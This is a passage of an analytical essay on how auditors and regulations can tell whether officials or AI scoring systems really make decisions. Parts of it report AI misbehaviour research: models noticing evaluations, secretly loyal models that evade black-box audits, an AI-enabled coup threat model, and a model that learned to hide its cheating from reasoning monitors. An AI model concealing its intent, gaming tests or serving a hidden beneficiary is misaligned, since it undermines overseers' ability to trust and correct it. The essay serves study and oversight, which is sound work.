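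AISI has been tracking this in models it examines before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to the model in the July incident, considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

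A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently as a result. Anthropic has looked for such a link in a model's internal workings as well as its words. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for another recent model. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap because readers cannot tell whether the test results are too flattering, too harsh or about right.

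A model that suspects a test may behave better, as an employee would, but the July incident suggests that it may also behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may not be real. Good behaviour in a staged test deserves less weight, and an auditor of the benefits office would do better to examine what the system did with real claims.

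### Systems with a hidden loyalty

Most of the influence considered so far is unintended. But a person who controls a system could also secretly make it serve them, as in the earlier example of a manager who has the supplier lower the threshold for refusals.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider an extreme version of this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone trying to seize power illegally has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse, stall or warn others. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI capable of doing the helpers' work would remove this obstacle. One danger is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. Another is a secret loyalty, where someone involved in building a system makes it serve one person or group while it appears to serve its users. Armies and ministries might adopt such a system in good faith,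 and if AI systems came to design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The problem with tips would then affect a whole state, because the people who could have raised the alarm would no longer be doing the work.

Some steps in this argument have much better support than others. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets out three conditions for catastrophic harm. Someone must be able to train a secret loyalty into an AI system, the system must be able to hide that loyalty from developers and overseers, and the system must be capable enough and in the right places to act on it.

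Laboratory work supports the first condition, at least for narrow loyalties in fairly small models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built such models and found that questioning them revealed nothing unless the tester knew whom they served, but checking the training data exposed the problem. Auditors can also practise on the 56 models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which were given hidden behaviours, including some secret loyalties, that they do not disclose when asked.

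The second condition, concealment, is the least certain of the three. Unlike a user, a developer can inspect the training data and the model's internal workings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a self-assessment, rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, but lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

On the third condition, Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. That share rose quickly, but leading research projects is far short of commanding an army. A coup would also need a person willing to attempt one and institutions unable to stop it, so the whole scenario is much more speculative than any single step.

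An AI product has already shown an undisclosed tilt towards one person, apparently by accident. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes how, in July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People soon noticed, and xAI called the behaviour unintended. If so, it was not strictly a secret loyalty, because somebody has to put one there on purpose.

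A system might also hide its influence without anyone directing it to, if training gave it aims its developers did not want. Pistillo and colleagues think an AI company could eventually hand over its research to such a system without knowing. This is speculative as well, because the system would have to keep hiding its influence across a great deal of work, and recent incidents have left plenty of evidence.

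Secret loyalties may be easier to find than aims nobody intended. They have a beneficiary, so an auditor can list the people with the motive and access, and test whether the system favours them. One person is also unlikely to have corrupted every supplier. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* therefore recommends having models from different companies check each other's work, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to buy from several. A second supplier is a better safeguard against a planted loyalty than against an ordinary mistake, because models that share the errors described earlier, such as misreading the same tenancy agreement, need not favour the same politician. The protection would shrink if one company pulled far ahead of the rest, which the essay considers more likely than not.

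If the benefits office cannot tell how often the score changes a decision, it cannot tell whether somebody has changed the score. Suppose refusals rise from 30% to 33% after an update. An office with dated records of its software and decisions could find the update and ask who requested it, even before it knew whether the cause was a plot, a fault or a new kind of claim. Those records are worth keeping even if nobody ever attempts a coup. But to guard against deliberate concealment, neither the people who run the system nor the system itself must be able to alter them.

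## How can an auditor test who or what is deciding?

Suppose the benefits office has kept its records safe from tampering, and an outside auditor wants to find out whether its officers or its scoring system decides claims. She can borrow her basic methods from accountants. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing the controls behind a company's accounts, a control can be seriously weak even when the accounts contain no serious error. Similarly, officers may have stopped meaningfully reviewing claims even though the score has so far been right.

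### How an audit gathers evidence

Auditors often begin with a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin, through every computer system that handles it, to its final entry in the accounts. UWorld's *Which of the following most accurately describes the process of a walkthrough?*, an exam-preparation page for accountants, explains that the auditor may watch staff at work, question them, inspect documents and repeat their checks. At the benefits office, she would follow one refused claim from the post room. She might find that the system sorts claims into queues before any officer sees them, and that officers get half as long for each "high risk" claim, which the manual does not mention. The walkthrough would show her where the score could affect the result, but not how often it does.

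To find out who or what is deciding, the auditor has to test whether the control in the manual, an officer's review of every claim, works in practice. A signature proves only that somebody signed, so she needs evidence that the review can change the outcome.

She can't test every claim, so she draws a sample. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a guide to inspecting batches of goods, points out that a clean sample never proves that the rest are clean. But it does limit how common a problem is likely to be. If none of n randomly chosen claims has the problem, she can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 3/n of all claims. Sixty clean claims put the limit at 5%, and 300 put it at 1%. This works only if the sample is random. The PCAOB standard directs auditors to concentrate on the areas of highest risk. That should turn up more problems for the same effort, but it can't show how common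 they are elsewhere.

### What the office's own records can show

The auditor would sensibly start with data the office may already have, such as the override rate and the time officers spend on each claim. (All the figures for the benefits office in this section are illustrative.)

An override rate of 1% may mean that the system is very good or that nobody is checking it, so an auditor also needs an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. Suppose officers overruled the system on ten of 1,000 claims, and a panel of experienced officers then decides all 1,000 again without seeing the system's score. If the panel finds that the system was wrong on 11 claims, and the original officers had overruled it on ten of those, they caught nearly every error. If the panel finds 100 errors, the original officers caught at most a tenth of them.

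Even without a panel, the auditor can learn something from which officers overrule the system. In a fortnight, forty officers decide 6,000 claims, so an override rate of 1% means 60 overrides. If two officers who joined before the system arrived made 50 of them, the other 38 made only ten in 5,700 claims, or fewer than one in 500. She should also calculate the rate separately for refusals and approvals, because a score can influence one much more than the other, as the SCHUFA case showed.

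Review time is simpler to interpret, at least when it is very short. An officer in the earlier example needed 32 minutes to examine a claim properly. If the software's logs show a median of two minutes between opening a file and signing it, most claims did not get a proper review. A long time is much weaker evidence, since the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. The auditor can also compare review time with file length. Reading sixty pages takes longer than reading five, so if officers spend about twenty minutes on both kinds of file, they are probably not reading them.

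Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, recommends tracking both measures over time, along with the number of tasks an AI system handles (*Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, RAND, 2026). This is useful for an office whose override rate has gradually fallen over several years, but a falling rate might also mean that the supplier has improved the system. To tell the difference, the auditor has to change what officers see.

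### Tests that change what officers see

She could plant errors by taking closed claims whose correct outcome she knows, attaching a wrong recommendation to each and adding them to the officers' queues. She would block the letters so that no claimant loses money if an officer misses an error. If the officers catch none of 60 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably below about 5%, because officers who caught 5% of errors would have only about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of missing all 60. If they catch 30, the true rate is probably between 37% and 63%.

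The experiments on human reviewers described earlier worked similarly, but a test inside the office uses real files, and officers do not know which files are part of the test. The result depends heavily on which errors the auditor plants. Obvious errors, such as a recommendation to refuse somebody because she is 212 years old, would make the officers seem better at catching mistakes than they are. Errors that claimants have already exposed on appeal are a better choice because the system really made them. The auditor should also spread the 60 errors across many officers, since giving 20 to each of three officers would reveal little about the other 37.

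Planted errors test whether officers catch bad advice. To measure how much the score affects decisions on ordinary claims, the auditor can use blind parallel decisions. She randomly divides a batch of claims in two, and officers decide one half with the score and the other half without it. Suppose officers reach the same answer as the system in 80% of claims without the score and 98% with it. Seeing the score then reduces disagreements from 20 to two per 100 claims, which removes 18 of every 20. With 200 claims in each half, the auditor could say that the true difference in agreement rates is probably between 12 and 24 percentage points.

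The comparison shows that the score changes the result in about 18 claims out of 100, so independent agreement between officers and the system doesn't fully explain the 2% override rate. The panel could settle whether those changes are good. If it sided with the system on 12 of the 18 and with the unaided officers on six, the score would have made the office more accurate, although six claimants would have been better off without it. The comparison can understate the score's influence, because part of the 80% agreement may come from officers who learned the job from the score.

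The most direct test is to have officers decide old claims again with the advice changed. The auditor removes the names from 100 closed claims and gives each to two officers who have not seen it before. One sees a high risk score and the other a low one, whatever the system originally calculated. Suppose officers refuse 70 of the claims when shown high scores and 25 when shown low scores. If no officer refuses a claim because its score is low, about 25 claims fail on their contents, 30 succeed on their contents, and the outcome of the other 45 depends on the score.

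This comes close to what it means for the score to have real authority, because the officer would have signed either way. The 45 can be higher than the 18 from the blind comparison because it can include claims on which an unaided officer would have agreed with the system. The method's weakness is that officers may be less careful than usual because they know no family is waiting for the answer, or more careful because an auditor is watching. An auditor can look for signs of this by comparing how long officers spend on replayed claims and real ones.

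### When a group decides

One officer decides each claim in the benefits office, but boards, panels and committees decide together, so influencing one member may or may not change the outcome. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) analyse this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power.

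Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics for tracking how power shifts: how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who or what belongs to them. In a committee of five people that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If some members always vote as an AI system recommends, we can treat the system and those members as one participant that controls all their votes.

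| Members who always follow the system | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions without the system | Participants in the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If three of the five members follow the system, it decides every vote, though the minutes still show five people voting. Moon and Boudreaux identify the formal end state of this process as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. They intend it as a reference point, so that an organisation can tell how far it is from that state.

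The metrics change at different times. When the first member starts following the system, six of the ten possible all-human majorities are lost, but the number of minimal coalitions and the size of the smallest stay the same. Someone who tracked only the size would see no change until a second member started following it too, when only one all-human majority would be left.

The committee illustrates one of the model's three pathways, AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who belongs to the decisive groups. The second is human disenfranchisement, where fewer people hold decision-making roles, as when the benefits office cuts ten posts. The third is AI agenda control, where AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. If software reduces forty tenders to a shortlist of three, all five members may vote independently, and every metric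 based on their votes will look healthy. Boudreaux calls this "practically invisible" in the RAND interview, because people don't know about the options the AI excluded.

To calculate the metrics for a real committee, an auditor would need its voting rule, every member's vote and the system's recommendation each time. She would also need to know how members would have voted on different advice, because three members who have always agreed with the system may be following it or may find its reasons convincing. Finding this out takes the blind or replayed decisions described above. To test for agenda control, she would also need a record of the options the software left out, so that she could put a few back on the shortlist unmarked. If the committee picked them about as often as the others, the software had been removing options that people would have chosen.

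Real people also tend to follow advice most of the time rather than always. If each of the three followers voted with the system 98% of the time, independently of the others, its recommendation would win about 94% of the time when the other two members opposed it. The table would record this as complete control, or as no control if the auditor counted only people who always follow the system. The model therefore helps an auditor interpret the test results for a group, but it doesn't replace the tests, and it adds little when an officer decides alone.

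Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in the decisive coalitions of high-stakes institutions. Such a rule would work only if somebody measured how independently those people vote, because a regulator who only counted them would pass the committee with three followers. By June 2026, RAND was developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

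### Can an auditor rely on a model's own reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a scoring system is built on such a model, an auditor may find it seems easier to read that reasoning than to run all of these experiments to find out what drove the recommendation.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote out its plan to cheat in its reasoning. When they trained the model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed such plans, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. They therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on what models write in their reasoning.

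The researchers applied that penalty on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often models in ordinary use omit what drove an answer. But models can leave out what influenced them without any such penalty, sometimes only in the final answer. The investment adviser in So and Imas's experiment mentioned the chief executive's bonus in its working notes but not in its advice. An auditor would have needed to see those notes to know to test whether the bonus had influenced the advice.

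A model's written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a model writes that a claimant's surname suggests fraud, the auditor has found something serious. If the reasoning never mentions the surname, she still has to rerun the claim with a different surname to see whether the recommendation changes. She should also ask the supplier whether training ever rewarded or penalised the contents of the reasoning, since that affects how much she can infer from what the reasoning leaves out.

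### What audits of real algorithms have found

Public auditors have examined individual algorithms for several years, but they have usually asked more basic questions than who decides. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit developed requirements for government algorithms because the government had none. It then applied them to nine algorithms at nine organisations in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), and found that three met all the basic requirements and six did not. The court had looked for high-risk algorithms that affected many people, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would have failed.

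Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. In such an organisation, an auditor would be unlikely to use the access records to catch the manager in the earlier example who secretly has the threshold for refusals lowered. The migration directorate and the office responsible for identity data had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not check for itself whether its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecast where crime would happen.

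One of the three algorithms that passed the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) helped decide whether people were medically fit to drive, so an algorithm with serious consequences can meet the requirements. The audit also reports that when the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An auditor who withholds a score for a blind comparison should expect the same effects on a smaller scale.

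These findings mostly concern whether organisations control their algorithms, which has to be established before asking how far algorithms influence officials. An organisation that does not know who can change its software cannot say whose judgement the software reflects. The problem continued after 2022. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that around half of the 433 AI systems in the court's later survey had not had a proper risk assessment.

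New York City's Local Law 144 applies to an algorithm only if it has enough influence over a hiring or promotion decision. Employers may not use an automated tool for these decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, as *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains. That page is from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. A tool counts only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached on other grounds.

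This is a test of real authority, much like the EU court's "draws strongly". But employers largely apply it to themselves, and they have a stake in the answer. NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes the co-founder of an auditing firm, who said that many employers consider themselves exempt because their tool doesn't entirely replace human decisions. Under the city's definition, the law can cover a tool without it entirely replacing them. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every published bias audit up to November 2024 and found them for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. That figure is very low, but it doesn't measure how many companies broke the law, because some of the others may not use such tools in New York.

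In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. The auditors tested the city's complaint system by calling its 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their test calls never reached the department responsible. They also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published bias audits. The department had identified one problem, whereas the auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. If all 17 were real and included the one the department identified, the department had caught about 6% of them.

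According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It accepted most of the recommendations, including a plan to interview employers and see demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A separate follow-up, reported in City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), found that the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on its own use of AI.

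Even with perfect enforcement, a tool could pass the bias audits while deciding every appointment, because the audits compare how often it selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. To find out whether a tool outweighs every other criterion, the city would need something like the blind comparison, with recruiters ranking the same candidates with and without the tool's score.

### Checking the paperwork or the work

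Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, has argued since the 1990s that audits can end up checking paperwork instead of the work it describes. According to a summary of his research for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, organisations changed to become auditable, mainly by adding numerical measures of performance. Value-for-money audits were supposed to examine whether policies worked, but in practice they tended to look at costs and countable outputs.

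This could easily happen at the benefits office. An auditor reports that refusals lack individual reasons, so the office adds a box for them. Officers have no more time than before, so they let a language model fill it in. A year later every file contains 200 well-written words about the claimant, and the auditor reports a great improvement. Convincing reasons used to take some effort to write, so they were at least weak evidence that someone had thought about the claim. They are hardly evidence now that a model can write them.

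A target for the override rate could do even more damage. Suppose the system is wrong on ten claims in 100, and managers who want to show that review is real require officers to overrule it on five. An officer without time to read the files picks five at random. On average she corrects half an error and creates four and a half new ones, so the office meets its target while the number of wrong decisions rises from ten to 14.

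Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, finds that accounting and auditing do not inherently undermine what they examine and may add value. Auditors can best answer his criticism of auditing by choosing evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. An officer cannot match her blind decision to a score she has not seen, and nobody can prepare documents for a planted error without knowing which claim contains it. The New York test calls succeeded for a similar reason. The city had a complaints hotline on paper, but when auditors called it, they found that it failed.

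This reply is convincing about individual tests, but it doesn't explain why organisations would choose the demanding ones. Reviewing documents is convenient for both sides because the auditor can finish on time and the office knows what to prepare. Staff time is a weaker excuse for avoiding the demanding tests than it may appear, since deciding 200 extra claims without the score, at 32 minutes each, would take one officer a little over 13 working days, or the whole office about a third of a day. The greater obstacle is probably that the director might not like the result.

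### Auditors who use AI themselves

An auditor who tests whether officers rely too much on software may also be relying on software. Graham (2026) reports in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* that the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses Copilot Chat, an AI assistant, to review material from its inspections of healthcare facilities. The material includes interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and inspectors' physical observations.

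There is a good case for having software read every claim. Suppose that 30 of the benefits office's 6,000 claims contain a note showing that an officer signed without reading the file. An auditor who reads a random 60 claims has only about a 26% chance of seeing any of these notes. Software that read all 6,000 and recognised 70% of the notes would find 21. Giving up that coverage merely because the software is imperfect would be a mistake.

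The auditor risks ending up in the officers' position. If she reads a summary of forty interviews, she sees the conclusions without the evidence and can't notice a hesitant answer that the summary left out. If her software uses the same model as the office's, it may also make the errors she is looking for. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors who want to use other people's work must assess those people's competence and objectivity, and may not use the work of someone with little objectivity, however competent. The standard defines objectivity as the ability to work impartially and with intellectual honesty. It is not obvious how to assess intellectual honesty in a language model, though an auditor can at least find out who supplied the model and whether the organisation under audit chose it.

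An auditor who uses AI to summarise interview transcripts can test its competence with her own methods. Before relying on the summaries, she could add an awkward remark to some of the transcripts, such as an officer saying that "nobody here opens the file any more", and count how many of their summaries mention it. If none of 60 did, she would have to read the interviews herself.

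## Which standing rules make a decision traceable to its maker?

An auditor's tests show how the benefits office worked while she was there. If officers stop reading files six months after she leaves, she won't find out until she comes back. Standing rules work every day, by making the office keep records or by letting people demand answers from it. A claimant the office has refused would want to know who is responsible, which system played a part, and why her claim in particular failed. Few rules help with all three questions.

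### A name for every task

British banks have to settle who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. This rule grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, after which regulators could hold the people who had run the failed banks responsible for very little. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards explained that senior bankers knew nobody would punish them for what they could not see, so they "promptly donned the blindfolds". Where that didn't work, they argued that everyone had shared in the decision, which the commission called the "Murder on the Orient Express defence". McGoey calls this kind of deliberate blindness strategic ignorance, and Thompson calls the difficulty of assigning responsibility for a shared decision the problem of many hands.

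The Senior Managers Regime has covered banks since 2016 and many other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities setting out what they answer for. The bank also keeps a map showing how the statements fit together and who reports to whom, so that a supervisor can look for tasks that nobody is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can fine the manager in charge of that area, but the regulator must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

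Managers can be held responsible for software too. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not get into their accounts. Five years later the regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not supervising the supplier properly. The regime established who was responsible, but it did not speed up detection, because customers noticed the failure at once.

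The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the two regulators that run the regime, reviewed it in 2020. Nearly all the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. Firms have some reason to tell their regulator this, and an opinion survey can't show whether banks now find their mistakes sooner. *Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes* (2026) also credits the regime with raising standards, but adds that the industry has consistently complained about the paperwork.

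The government and the regulators are making the regime lighter. They consulted in July 2025 and published the first changes in April 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists changes to the statements and maps among them. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the aim is to halve the overall burden while keeping individual accountability, and that the rest of the reduction needs new legislation. Keeping the maps current matters a lot, because a supervisor who opens an old one may find the name of somebody who has left.

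At the benefits office, such a statement might make one deputy director answerable for how officers use the score. She might still not know that they had stopped disagreeing with it, but she would have a reason to ask for the override rate, because a regulator might count not asking as a failure to take reasonable steps. This incentive to ask is the regime's most useful feature for detecting a shift of authority.

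Australia is trying something similar for AI in government. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and gives agencies a year to name an owner for every use of AI it covers. Agencies must also list those uses in an internal register and send it to the DTA every six months. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* requires the owner to assess the system's impact and monitor it regularly. But agencies can split the role between several people, and owners can delegate the work, so responsibility could still be spread across many people, which the rule was designed to prevent. The register must include the owner's email address and the system's risk rating, but not how often staff depart from the system's recommendations. The deadline is mid-December 2026, so it's too early to know how well agencies have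 complied.

### People with the standing to object

US bank supervisors took a different approach in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. It defined a model broadly, as a method that turns data into numerical estimates, such as a pricing formula or a credit score. Supervisors expected banks to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. They also expected banks to arrange "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in its success and have enough influence to get it changed. By this standard, the compliance staff had not provided effective challenge, even if their question was a good one, because Kerviel's manager was able to ignore it.

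An inventory of this kind can show which system a bank used, and the challenge may expose errors in that system. But the guidance was designed to catch bad models, not staff who passively accept their output. It called for banks to track how often employees overrode a model and treated a high rate as a sign that the model might need rebuilding, but it had no similar warning about a low rate. A bank that followed the guidance fully could have seen its override rate fall from 20% to 2% and concluded that the model was improving.

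On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) asks banks to fit their approach to their own size and risks, and is mainly relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG explains that regulators can still step in if weak model controls lead to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

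Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that the new guidance does not apply to generative or agentic AI, which is the bigger change for tracing decisions. The guidance therefore covers a statistical credit score but not a language model that drafts the reasons for refusing a loan. This exclusion is defensible, because methods for checking numerical estimates don't transfer easily to text. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about such systems, but until they write rules for them, the newest systems have the least specific rules. It is hard to say whether 15 years of effective challenge made banks quicker to find faulty models, because examiners keep their findings on individual banks confidential.

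### What the EU will require, and from when

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering all three of the refused claimant's questions. It treats deciding who is eligible for public benefits as a high-risk use of AI. The supplier must build such a system to log events automatically and to allow proper human oversight. The people overseeing it should be able to disregard its output, and the supplier must help them stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Public authorities must register their use of the system in an EU database. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

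Several gaps in these duties could affect the benefits office. Its officers have authority and could easily be trained, but the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a claim. The Act specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as live face recognition, and those logs must include who checked each result. For a benefits score, the supplier could log that the system produced 0.81 at 10:42 without logging whether the officer opened the file.

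Six months of logs is also a short record for a change that takes years. If the office's override rate fell from 20% to 2% over three years, by the same proportion each month, the last six months of logs would show it going from about 2.9% to 2%. An analyst might notice that drop, but it would look like a small adjustment. To see that officers had once disagreed ten times as often, the office would have to keep at least its monthly totals for much longer than the Act requires.

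None of these duties applies to the office yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes on the high-risk list, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Registration and the right to an explanation depend on the same definition of high-risk, which takes effect on the same dates. Systems already in use before then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. The benefits office therefore has more than three and a half years to comply if it does not significantly change its system's design.

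A system on the high-risk list is also exempt if its supplier judges that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so the benefits score would stay covered. A program that only summarises each claimant's file might qualify, even though officers who read only the summary would be relying on it entirely.

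The European Commission wanted to stop making suppliers register the systems they exempt. According to Cooley (2026), lawmakers refused but agreed to a simpler form. Suppliers must still enter which ground for exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise why it applies. They must keep their full assessment, which a national authority can ask to see but a journalist or claimant can't. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to spot a supplier who has underestimated its own influence.

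### Rules that assume the answer

American and British rules also depend on how much a system influences decisions. In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets stricter requirements for AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test these systems in advance, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people overseeing them. Where appropriate, they must also offer the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they must stop using any system that falls short unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

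The British government has a public register with a similar threshold. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires departments, and other public bodies that deal directly with the public, to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that qualifies. A tool qualifies if it significantly influences public decisions or interacts directly with the public, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

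The American and British thresholds are circular, because an office has to know how much it relies on a tool before it can apply them. An office that has not noticed that its score is deciding claims will honestly describe the score as one factor among several, and may then leave it out. The same can happen with a tool that had little influence when it was classified but has a great deal three years later. The EU's rule on profiling avoids the problem because it depends on what a system does with people's data, which an office can establish without knowing how much its staff rely on the system. An American or British agency could avoid it by running a blind comparison every year or so, but neither threshold requires one.

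Publication has improved a lot in Britain. The register held seven records in March 2024, when only eight of 32 public bodies told the National Audit Office that they always or usually complied, Computer Weekly reported. It held 33 when a committee of MPs complained in 2025 that too few departments were reporting, according to The Stack. *Designing transparency for government AI* puts the total at 125 by the spring of 2026. The Government Digital Service, which runs the scheme, announced that departments had published records for every qualifying tool they had identified as of March 2025, and called this a full picture of central government services. But it covers only the tools departments had found by then, and California's jump from no high-risk systems to six shows how much a first search can miss. It also leaves out arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent agencies that run many public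 services. The service also evaluated whether the records improved public understanding and trust, but that doesn't show whether a record has ever helped anyone catch a faulty tool.

Australia asks its agencies for a general statement about their use of AI. Pan, Gong and colleagues searched for these statements in November 2025 and found 101, while 72 eligible bodies had none (*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, 2026). A University of Sydney team counted only 30 bodies without one, and the Digital Transformation Agency considered all 30 exempt (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). The counts seem to differ largely because of disagreement about which bodies the policy binds, so the Sydney researchers sensibly recommend publishing an explicit list.

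The statements that exist tend to describe rules more than systems. A typical one is about 500 words long and written at a university reading level. Pan and colleagues found that every statement discussed compliance with regulations, in eight passages on average, but only 41% defined what the agency meant by AI. The Sydney team wants the standard rewritten so that agencies have to give useful information to meet it. A claimant who was refused would still not know, after reading her agency's statement, whether a score had counted against her.

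Comparing dated statements over time can be useful. APS AI Tracker's *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission* follows the regulator of Australia's disability services. Until February 2026, the regulator stated that it used no AI. In its replacement statement, it disclosed several tools and promised not to use browser-based AI to make or determine regulatory decisions. On 4 December 2026, the tracker recorded another rewrite, which named an accountable official and added a register but no longer contained that promise. The regulator still says that AI makes no regulatory decisions.

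Dropping a sentence doesn't prove that practice has changed, and the tracker could misjudge a change because it uses a language model to read them. The more interesting disclosure is that software now analyses complaints and incident reports to help staff decide which need attention first. Staff could make every regulatory decision themselves and still never get to a serious complaint that the software had ranked near the bottom. A promise about who makes decisions does not cover this kind of influence, which Tang eunuchs had over the emperor's reports.

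### Patrols and alarms

Registers and logs help only if somebody reads them. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared this kind of oversight to a police patrol, in which the US Congress examines a sample of what government agencies do and looks for violations. The alternative is a system of fire alarms, which are rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, object to them and seek a remedy. In answer to the complaint that Congress neglected to supervise agencies, McCubbins and Schwartz argued that its members sensibly prefer alarms, because patrols waste time on decisions nobody minds and miss violations outside the sample. With alarms, they argued, members hear the complaints voters care about, and citizens and interest groups do most of the monitoring.

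The argument for alarms is about what suits legislators, so it doesn't follow that alarms find every kind of problem sooner. Somebody has to raise the alarm, and a refused claimant, unlike Robodebt's victims, may not suspect an error. People with little money or English are also less likely to appeal, even if they suspect a mistake. Alarms therefore work best when the office has to tell people enough to recognise an error.

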